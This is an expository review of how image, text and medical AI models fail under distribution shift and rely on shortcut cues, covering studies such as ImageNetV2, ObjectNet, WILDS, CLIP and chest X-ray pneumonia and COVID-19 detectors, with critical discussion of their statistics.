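HANS and the cue-conflict images test whether models follow rules that researchers already suspected. A test set can also differ from the training data simply because someone collected it at another time, in another place or by another method. Failures on such data resemble those that users are likely to encounter, but are harder to explain because many things change at once.

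### Repeating the collection of ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded at around the same time, and showed them in grids of 48 to online workers, who picked out those showing a given category, such as goldfish. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The researchers then sampled ten photographs for each of the 1,000 categories, matching the selection frequencies of the original test photographs, and removed wrongly labelled ones by hand.

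Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. One possible reason is that developers had spent years comparing models on the same test images and had gradually tuned their models to them. In that case the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. A straight line fits the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

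A slope above 1 means each additional point of accuracy on the old test set came with more than one point on the new one. Recht and colleagues note that this doesn't rule out the possibility that tuning to the old test set contributed the same amount to every model's drop in accuracy.

Sampling the photographs in two other ways led to a better explanation. All three test sets came from the same pool and had correct labels.

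| Photographs chosen for each category | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Any with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The models did better on the photographs people found easiest to recognise than on the original test set. Their performance dropped most on the matched set, even though it should have been about as easy as the original.

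Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found, in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, that matching new Flickr photographs to ImageNet photographs by how many workers picked them had introduced a bias. They compare it to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping those that land heads every time, to match a pile of two-headed coins. The kept coins have the same record as the two-headed ones, but they will land heads only about half the time in further flips. Similarly, if most of the ten workers shown a Flickr photograph picked it, its score is more likely to be inflated by luck than the same score for an ImageNet photograph, because ImageNet's creators had already removed most of the confusing photographs.

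In their simplified model, two parameters, α and β, set the spread of true selection frequencies among the Flickr candidates. If *n* workers judge each photograph, the matched set is a mixture:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

The two *p* terms are the distributions of true selection frequencies in ImageNet and among the Flickr candidates. With ten workers and α = β = 2, about 29% of the matched set would be no easier than unfiltered Flickr photographs.

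Engstrom and colleagues then showed photographs from both test sets to new workers, 40 per photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. After correcting for the bias, they could not account for 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop.

Most of the drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from harder photographs, so its size is not evidence that the models used shortcuts. The correction doesn't rule out shortcuts, though, since some of these photographs may be harder for a model because a familiar cue is missing, such as the usual background.

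### Photographs taken to order

*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) changed the conditions much more, but did not target a particular model's weakness. People who share photographs online tend to show objects in typical places and from typical angles. To avoid this, the researchers paid 5,982 online workers to photograph household objects at home. Instructions on the worker's phone specified a randomly chosen room, viewpoint and rotation, from four rooms, three viewpoints and 50 rotations. The researchers discarded about half of the results, leaving 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet.

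On those 113 categories, six networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet's own test images. ResNet-152 got 29% right. In a preliminary test, seven people who were asked which objects were present scored about 95%.

Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the unusual rooms, viewpoints and rotations. Within each category, they ranked the four rooms by ResNet-152's accuracy, then averaged the accuracy at each rank over all categories. The gap between best and worst was about 15 points for rooms, 15 for viewpoints and 20 for rotations.

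The ranking exaggerates these gaps because it includes differences due to chance. The shared categories have about 164 photographs each, or roughly 41 per room. At 29% accuracy, chance alone could separate the best and worst rooms by almost 15 percentage points on average, even if the room had no effect on the network. The reported gap is therefore weak evidence that ResNet-152 relied on backgrounds.

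A second experiment makes it less likely that the network did poorly on ObjectNet only because the photographs looked unfamiliar. The researchers retrained the network's last layer on some of the ObjectNet photographs. Using eight photographs per category raised accuracy from 29% to 39%, and using 64 raised it to only 50%. On eleven other datasets, eight images per category had raised accuracy by an average of about 37 points. ObjectNet remained difficult after the network had seen examples from it, though the cause could be hard images rather than a shortcut.

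Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, found that ObjectNet photographs are difficult partly because many contain several objects, while ImageNet photographs often show just one. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in each photograph and gave six networks only the contents of the box. Their accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than in Borji's own tests on whole photographs. One network recognised 27% of the bananas in whole photographs and 70% in the boxes. The gain was only about 10 points over the higher scores that Barbu and colleagues had published.

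Cropping removes both the background and other objects. A network might have improved because an unusual setting no longer misled it, or because it no longer named another object in the photograph, which is arguably not a mistake. Borji also found wrong labels, objects that people can barely recognise, and categories that are easy to confuse, such as bath towels and dishrags. Even if cropping added 30 points to the best published results, a gap of at least 15 points would remain, so clutter explains only part of the drop.

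### Shifts in practical applications

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with data from different cameras, regions, users or other sources. One, on tumours, uses data from several hospitals. Four others are below, with scores from ordinary training. The iWildCam score is an F1 averaged over species, and the rest are accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Task | Shift | Comparison score | Score under shift |
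|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera | Cameras in new places | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| FMoW | Identify land use in a satellite image | Later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Amazon | Predict a review's star rating | New reviewers, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 |

These figures can't show how common large drops are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets that had them. The researchers found only modest drops for many other shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews, such as changes over time.

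How much a model's performance appears to drop under distribution shift depends on the score used for comparison. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that counts heads of wheat in photographs of fields. If it is trained on European fields and does worse on North American ones, the reason may be that the North American fields are more densely planted and so harder for any model. To control for this, researchers can train a second model on data from both regions and test both models on the same new North American photographs.

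In the FMoW comparison, the model with some later images in its training data scored 48.6% on the worst region, and the model without them scored 32.3%. Both models were tested on the same images, so harder images can't explain the gap. But this comparison can't distinguish reliance on shortcuts from unfamiliar content. A model may fail on recent images because it relied on a background that has changed, or because it has never seen the newer kinds of building.

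The Amazon comparison is less well controlled. It compares the average accuracy with the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Some reviewers would fall well below the average by chance, even if the model worked equally well on everyone's writing.

Of the four datasets, CivilComments provides the best evidence of a shortcut because it has a known spurious correlation. Toxicity classifiers can learn to associate mentions of groups such as Muslims or gay people with toxicity, and so flag harmless comments that mention them. Koh and colleagues tried a training method that gives more weight to the group with the highest loss. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 56.0% to 70.0%, as one would expect if the model had relied on the correlation. The method didn't help on the other datasets.

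Koh and colleagues also used a dataset of New York police stops to train models to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of having a weapon had one. Accuracy differed greatly between racial groups and between places. Training models on the groups and places with the worst results didn't shrink the differences. They concluded that the data were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. Without that check, they could easily have attributed the differences to a distribution shift.

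### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on the old ImageNet test set almost determined its accuracy on the new one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how general this pattern is. They trained many models on the same data and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. A model that lost no accuracy under the shift would lie on the diagonal.

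On many datasets the points instead formed a nearly straight line below the diagonal. The line fits best with both axes on the probit scale, which stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. It explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% among 162 models on FMoW. On the datasets where Miller and colleagues varied the training, more data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. They note that earlier researchers had seen the same pattern on new test sets for SQuAD, so it isn't confined to images.

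Recht and colleagues had already shown how such a line could arise. Suppose that the difficulty τ of the images in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Suppose also that model *j* has a skill *s*<sub>j</sub> and classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(*s*<sub>j</sub> − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Averaging over the images gives the model's accuracy:

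$$a_j = \Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

The probit scale plots Φ⁻¹(*a*), which is a linear function of skill on any test set of this kind. The accuracies on two test sets, numbered 1 and 2, must therefore lie on a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{j,2}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{j,1}) + v, \qquad u = \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+1}}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

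If the second set is harder on average but equally varied, then *u* is 1 and *v* is negative, which puts the whole line below the diagonal. Recht and colleagues offer this account, in which no model uses a shortcut, as an illustration rather than the true explanation. It shows that accuracy can drop regularly across many models without a shortcut. The line doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because models trained on the same data may share one and lose accuracy in a similarly regular way.

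The line is useful as a baseline. A more accurate model usually does better under the shift too, so a high OOD score doesn't show that a training method made the model more robust. Researchers therefore measure effective robustness, the height of a model above the line:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))$$

Here β gives the OOD accuracy the line predicts from in-distribution accuracy. For a model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet, the formula of Recht and colleagues predicts about 63% on ImageNetV2. If the model scored 69% instead, its effective robustness would be 6 percentage points.

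Accuracy under a shift is not always linearly related to in-distribution accuracy. On the tumour images in WILDS, models with an in-distribution accuracy of 95% scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. For models trained from scratch on iWildCam, a linear fit explained only 54% of the variation.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies label noise as one cause of failure. It trains networks on coloured digits much like those of Arjovsky and colleagues, then tests them on a correctly labelled set in which colour is less closely linked to the label. When networks fitted noisy training labels exactly, higher in-distribution accuracy no longer came with higher OOD accuracy. The usual relation returned when the training labels were clean or when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels. The paper reports a similar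 breakdown on satellite images. Choosing the model with the best in-distribution test score is therefore riskier when the training labels are unreliable.

### How CLIP rose above the line

For several years, no training method moved models far above the line on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. CLIP was the first widely noticed exception. Typical ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP models lose 6. CLIP learned from captions and trained on 400 million images, far more than ImageNet contains.

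Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, separated the possible causes of CLIP's robustness. To test the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on these images and texts using CLIP's method, and an ordinary classifier on the same images and their category labels. At a given ImageNet accuracy, the CLIP-style models did about as well on the shifted test sets as ordinary ImageNet models, so captions alone brought little or no extra robustness. The CLIP-style models reached at most 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, so this experiment alone leaves some doubt about larger models.

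A second experiment kept the varied images and removed most of the language. Fang and colleagues took 15 million captioned photographs from a broader Flickr collection, trained a network on the images alone, and then fine-tuned it as a classifier, using labels they found by searching the captions for category names. The classifier was about as accurate as a CLIP model, though it had no language model. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of the data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which counts against dataset size as the cause of robustness.

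Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more varied training images. Language helped indirectly, because captions allowed training on images that nobody had sorted into categories.

This result fits a shortcut explanation, since the link between cows and grass is weaker in a collection that shows cows in many places. It also fits the simpler explanation that a broad collection probably includes drawings, odd angles and cluttered rooms, which makes the test images more familiar. Effective robustness can't show whether a model has stopped using a shortcut or has already seen images like those in the test.

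### Tracing the errors of vision-language models

Varied training data don't remove every misleading correlation. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for such correlations in vision-language models by starting from the models' mistakes. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, taken from existing tests, and then narrowed down its errors.

1. GPT-4o answered 11,225 questions wrongly. The researchers asked it which of these errors might come from a spurious correlation, and it proposed 1,717.
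2. People reviewed the proposals and accepted 194. In one type of case, a model says that it is raining because someone holds an umbrella, although the sun is visible.
3. For each accepted case, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all twenty.
4. The researchers kept a case if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 points less accurate on the pictures with the cue.

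This left 124 cases, each with one original picture and ten generated pictures that contain the cue. Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models. The table gives some of their accuracies in per cent. The last column shows accuracy on questions drawn at random from the same tests.

| Model | Original pictures | Generated pictures with the cue | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
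| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9 | 42.4 | 77.6 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

No model beat guessing on the original pictures. GPT-4o could not have done so, because the researchers had selected questions it got wrong, so the other models' scores are more informative. A model that was only confused by the pictures would be guessing and score near 40.7%. Lower scores suggest that a shared cause leads different models to the same wrong answers.

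The comparison with random questions is weaker evidence, because those questions differ in much more than the cue. Step 4 is the only direct test of the cue, and it uses only ten pictures of each kind. If a cue had no effect and a model was right half the time, its accuracy would still be at least 30 points lower with the cue about 13% of the time. With three independent models, at least one would show a drop that large about a third of the time. Of the accepted cases, 64% passed, so many of the cues probably do have an effect, but some probably passed by chance.

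The paper's definition of a spurious correlation is also loose. It fits the example of a person walking with ski poles who is mistaken for a skier, but another example, a mannequin mistaken for a person, looks more like an ordinary error in recognising an object.

Warning the models about misleading cues helped. Prompting GPT-4o to first describe possible spurious features and then avoid relying on them raised its accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9% on the original pictures and from 42.9% to 58.1% on the generated ones. Its accuracy on random questions fell by only about two points. So the model could sometimes extract the right answer but gave the wrong one without the warning.

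Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on generated pictures for some of the cases and tested it on the others. Its accuracy rose from 41.6% to 80.0% on original pictures but fell from 73.4% to 56.8% on random questions. They suggest that models need shortcuts for part of their ordinary performance. The gain and the loss could also both have come from the model learning to reject the most obvious answer, which was wrong in most of its training examples but is right for most ordinary questions.

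The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how often the strongest models of late 2026 make such mistakes.

### Do out-of-distribution scores reveal shortcuts?

The choice of test set can change which model or method looks best. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared benchmarks made to evaluate remedies for spurious correlations. The best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another, and some benchmarks were not meaningful measures. Bell and colleagues advise developers to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

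General OOD tests are less closely tied to any particular shortcut. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked whether the models that rely least on shortcuts score best on such tests. They took ten question-answering models trained on SQuAD, including five of the most downloaded on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and ranked them in two ways.

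One ranking used the share of exactly correct answers on each of five other question-answering datasets. The other used reliance on five shortcuts that earlier studies had found:

- choosing an answer close to words from the question;
- choosing the first name or place of the type the question asks for;
- choosing an answer that matches rare words in the question;
- choosing an answer that shares any words with the question;
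- choosing an answer of a typical length.

Researchers measured a model's reliance on a shortcut by dividing SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't. Reliance is the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second. For example, BERT-base's accuracy fell by 11.6% when the answer was not close to words from the question, while a large ELECTRA model's fell by 5.0%.

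They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. If *C* is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, and *D* the number that they put in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

The table gives τ between accuracy on each test set and low average reliance on the shortcuts. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation. The last column is from a separate experiment in which the researchers trained RoBERTa-Large on each dataset and measured its average reliance.

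| Dataset | τ when used as a test | Reliance when used for training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

(For TriviaQA, the paper also gives a τ of 0.87 in another place.)

Ranking models by their accuracy on TriviaQA put about 90% of model pairs in the same order as ranking them by how little they relied on shortcuts. The figure was 85% for ordinary SQuAD accuracy and about 55% for NaturalQuestions, close to the 50% expected by chance. A developer who picked the most accurate model on NaturalQuestions or NewsQA would have chosen T5-Large, whose average reliance on shortcuts was 4.7%, over the ELECTRA model, whose average was 3.6%.

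With only ten models, small differences between these correlations mean little. Even if two rankings were unrelated, τ would vary by about 0.25 in either direction. TriviaQA's advantage over ordinary testing amounts to two or three pairs of models out of 45. The low values for SearchQA and NaturalQuestions are more noteworthy because they fall well below the value for the ordinary test, which needs no additional dataset. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting causes the low values. SearchQA paragraphs, for example, contain markers between sections, so a score on that dataset may mostly reflect how well a model handles the markers.

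Even the high correlations don't show that OOD tests detect shortcuts. They could arise mostly because larger pretrained models tend to be better at everything, including questions that no shortcut solves. The measure of shortcut reliance has a related weakness, since questions that a shortcut can't solve may also be harder for other reasons.

The training experiment suggests why an OOD test can miss a shortcut. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on the SQuAD shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself. The same cues evidently predict answers in those datasets too, so a model that uses them may lose little accuracy when it is tested on a different dataset. Yet TriviaQA was the best dataset for ranking models, so a dataset isn't necessarily a bad test for shortcuts just because models trained on it learn them.

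A shortcut can go undetected if it also works in the new test set, as the two-cue example from the background section shows. Suppose the spurious cue matches the label in 85% of the new test set. A model that uses only that cue drops just five points, to 85%, and still beats a model that uses only the intended cue and stays at 80%. Someone judging by the small drop or the higher OOD score would favour the wrong model.

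A drop in accuracy can also be mistaken for evidence of a shortcut. If the new photographs are so blurred that the intended cue can be read correctly only 65% of the time, the model that uses no shortcut loses 15 points of accuracy. Wrong labels or unfamiliar objects could have the same effect.

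## Reports from medicine and other practical uses

In internal validation, medical researchers test a diagnostic model on held-out patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data. In external validation, they test it on patients from other hospitals. If the model does worse in external validation, researchers can't tell from the drop alone what caused it, as with a drop on any newly collected test set. In the best-known medical cases, they ran further checks to find out which cue the model followed. Most of these models were research prototypes tested on hospital data, but one was a product approved for sale in Europe.

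### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. They had 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 42,396 from Mount Sinai, and kept 3,807 from Indiana for external validation.

They report results as the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

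| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals did very well on the pooled test, but within either hospital it did only about as well as a network trained there alone. This is because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. A network that recognises the hospital can give every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher pneumonia score, which improves its pooled result but doesn't help it distinguish between patients at the same hospital.

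Suppose that a share *a* of the X-rays with pneumonia and a share *b* of those without it come from Mount Sinai. If ties count as half, ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + a - b}{2}$$

In the full dataset, 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20.1% of those without it came from Mount Sinai Hospital. A rule that scores each X-ray only by its hospital would therefore have an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set.

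To check whether a network could recognise the hospital, the researchers trained one solely for that task. It misidentified only 12 of 22,062 NIH test X-rays and 2 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But the tokens weren't necessary. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

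This shows that the cue was available, and a further experiment gives good evidence that the pneumonia networks used it. The researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied how unevenly pneumonia was split between the two while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
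| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the internal and external scores were almost the same. As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the internal score rose above the external one. It is less certain that the networks became worse on the Indiana X-rays, because only 39 of those showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals overlap.

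The practical harm is easier to see in false alarms. Zech and colleagues set each threshold to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening programme might. The network trained on both hospitals then wrongly flagged 29% of the healthy X-rays in the pooled test and 77% of those from Indiana. It also wrongly flagged 77% of those from NIH, so the pooled score was misleading even about a hospital whose data the network had trained on.

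Training and testing at a single hospital may not solve the problem. Another network correctly classified all 6,254 test X-rays from Mount Sinai as inpatient or emergency, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with light and dark inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. They didn't test whether the pneumonia networks used the difference.

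The researchers also could not determine which differences between the hospitals mattered most. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also used a broader criterion, counting an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

### COVID-19 detectors

In early 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their positive and negative examples from different sources, so a network could use any difference between the sources to predict the label. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated what such networks learn. They had to rebuild the models because researchers usually published training instructions rather than the models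 themselves, DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*).

The first of their two datasets copied the usual practice. It combined 112,120 NIH X-rays, all negative, with 408 images from an online collection that people had assembled largely from figures in scientific papers. The second was meant to be better, with 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive X-rays from the same region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues trained on each dataset and tested on both:

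| Trained on | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and online collection | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Spanish hospitals | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The networks lost roughly half of their performance above the chance level of 0.5. One explanation that doesn't involve shortcuts is that the labels meant different things. Images in scientific papers probably show visible disease, while many of the Spanish patients had a positive laboratory test but may have had normal lungs. The researchers relabelled the Spanish images so that only those with visible signs counted as positive, then retrained the networks. Most of the gap remained, with an external AUC of 0.74 and an internal AUC of 0.973.

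The researchers then looked for the cues with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders. Saliency maps can mislead, so the researchers also edited some of these cues directly. When they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the network's estimated probability that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four had a larger effect.

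The edit had much less effect on the positive X-ray, where the estimate stayed near 99%. The marker was therefore one cue among several. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image also raised the estimate, though not enough to change the diagnosis. These edits to a few X-rays are strong evidence about those images, but they can't show how much of the overall performance each cue explains.

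A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, supports the idea that combining sources caused much of the trouble. It tested whether image sharpness or contrast alone could separate positive from negative X-rays. These cues separated them in COVIDx, an early open dataset made by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The study tested only those two cues, so the curated datasets may contain other shortcuts.

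### Shortcuts that external validation misses

External validation, like any new test set, misses a shortcut that also works at the second hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is much easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A network that detects drains could do well at any hospital that follows the same practice but miss the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Zech and colleagues give this example and warn that such a model might generalise well but have little clinical use.

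According to *RoentMod*, networks can also estimate a patient's age, sex and size from an X-ray, and may use them as shortcuts when a disease is more common in one group. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction of the X-ray beam, could still do so on external images. They conclude that only a minority of their COVID-19 networks' performance came from real signs of disease. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining performance on external images came from shortcuts that also worked on those images.

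Researchers can also check for shortcuts by hiding the relevant organ, which doesn't require data from a second hospital. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays from one of the Spanish collections. They trained some networks on images with a black rectangle over the lungs, much like a partial-input baseline for text. These networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's sex, birth year and the X-ray view scored 0.72 and 0.60.

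Sourget and colleagues also tested networks trained on whole X-rays. The networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. With only the lungs visible, they scored near or below chance for three of five conditions. The masks may explain part of this result, because they cut exactly along the edge of the lungs and fluid collects near that edge. Scores recovered when the researchers left a wide margin visible around the lungs.

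The second task, detecting the eye disease glaucoma, gave a more reassuring result. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc at the back of the eye, and networks did worse when trained and tested with the disc hidden. They scored 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask, compared with 0.68 for whole images and 0.78 for the disc alone.

### Ink around a mole

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with purple ink before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested how these markings affect a network already approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin lesions.

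The researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas) before and after marking them with ink. They also cropped the photographs to remove the ink. The table gives sensitivity, the share of melanomas that the network detected, and specificity, the share of harmless moles that it correctly identified as harmless.

| Photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 moles | AUC |
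|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

This comparison identifies the cue much more clearly than a comparison between hospitals, because the lesions were the same and little except the ink had changed. Relying on the AUC alone would have led a doctor to badly underestimate the problem. The ink raised the scores of harmless moles enough to more than triple the false alarms, but the AUC fell by only 0.047, because it measures ranking and does not depend on the threshold for an alarm.

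Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common around melanomas in the training photographs. That would make ink a clear example of a shortcut, but their explanation remains a hypothesis. Bluish areas can also be a real sign of melanoma, so the network may have mistaken ink for pigment. Because the cropped photographs produced fewer false alarms than photographs that had never contained ink, something else in the surrounding skin, or simply the closer view, must also have affected the results.

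The device was on the market, but this was a planned experiment and does not document any harm to patients. In ordinary use, the likely harm would be unnecessary referrals and operations.

### Phishing emails

The evidence from text is more limited. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) studied research models rather than email filters in use. They fine-tuned three open language models, with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters each, to separate spam and phishing from legitimate email. They trained one version of each model on about 33,700 emails from the Enron collection, which dates from the early 2000s, and another on a mixture of Enron, the more varied SpamAssassin collection and phishing emails from around 2020.

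| Model | Trained and tested on Enron (F1) | Trained and tested on the mixture (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.665 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.597 | 0.913 |
| Mistral | 0.809 | 0.838 |

Each score in the table comes from held-out emails of the kind used in training, so the table contains no external validation. The scores show that the models differed in how well they learned each collection, although Bobe and colleagues describe Llama's lower score on the mixture as a failure to generalise.

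The researchers looked for the cues with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word pushes a prediction towards spam or legitimate. The dataset labels one computer-security newsletter as spam, but the Gemma model trained on the mixture classified it as legitimate. Words such as "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the prediction towards legitimate and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". The researchers conclude from examples like this that the model treats a formal, professional style as a sign of legitimacy.

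If that is right, an attacker could get past the filter by writing like a company. But a few emails are weak support for a general rule, and a professional newsletter is a debatable example of spam. A better test would be to rewrite phishing emails in a formal style, keep their requests and links, and check whether the filter's predictions change.

Wrong labels add to the uncertainty. The researchers found a well-known advance-fee scam labeled as legitimate in its dataset. Their Gemma model confidently predicted a different label for 18% of the examples across the three collections, though some of those predictions are presumably wrong.

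### How common is the problem?

These cases show that shortcuts arise in models built for practical tasks, including one approved product. They don't show how often this happens, because researchers choose models and datasets they have reason to suspect and are less likely to publish a paper about a model that passes every check. The reports on the glaucoma networks and the curated COVID-19 datasets are useful partly because their checks mostly found no shortcuts.

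A fair estimate of the share of models affected by shortcut learning would require the same checks on a representative sample. For a long time, developers rarely did even the simplest check, external validation. *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* examined 23 studies of COVID-19 diagnosis from scans and X-rays. Seven used external validation, including only one of the 11 that used chest X-rays. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a systematic review that found few clinically viable COVID-19 imaging models after a year of the pandemic, and calls shortcut learning a major reason. This informed judgement doesn't give the share of models affected.

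Larger datasets won't necessarily make the problem less common. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that hospitals collect records and images to treat patients, so the data reflect local equipment and habits. Collecting more data in the same way preserves those patterns, and a more capable model may exploit them more efficiently.

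## Training experiments and theory on which cue a network learns

Natural datasets contain many cues, and researchers rarely know how well each one predicts the label. In a training experiment, they add the cues themselves, set how reliably each one predicts the label, and test the trained network on examples where the cues disagree. This helps them study why a network relies on one cue instead of another, which is hard to learn from a model that has already been trained.

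### An easy cue against a hard one

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, created images that varied in shape, texture and colour. In some training sets, two of these properties always went together (every triangle was red, for example), so either one predicted the label. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the network's activations to measure how much information the activations held about each property.

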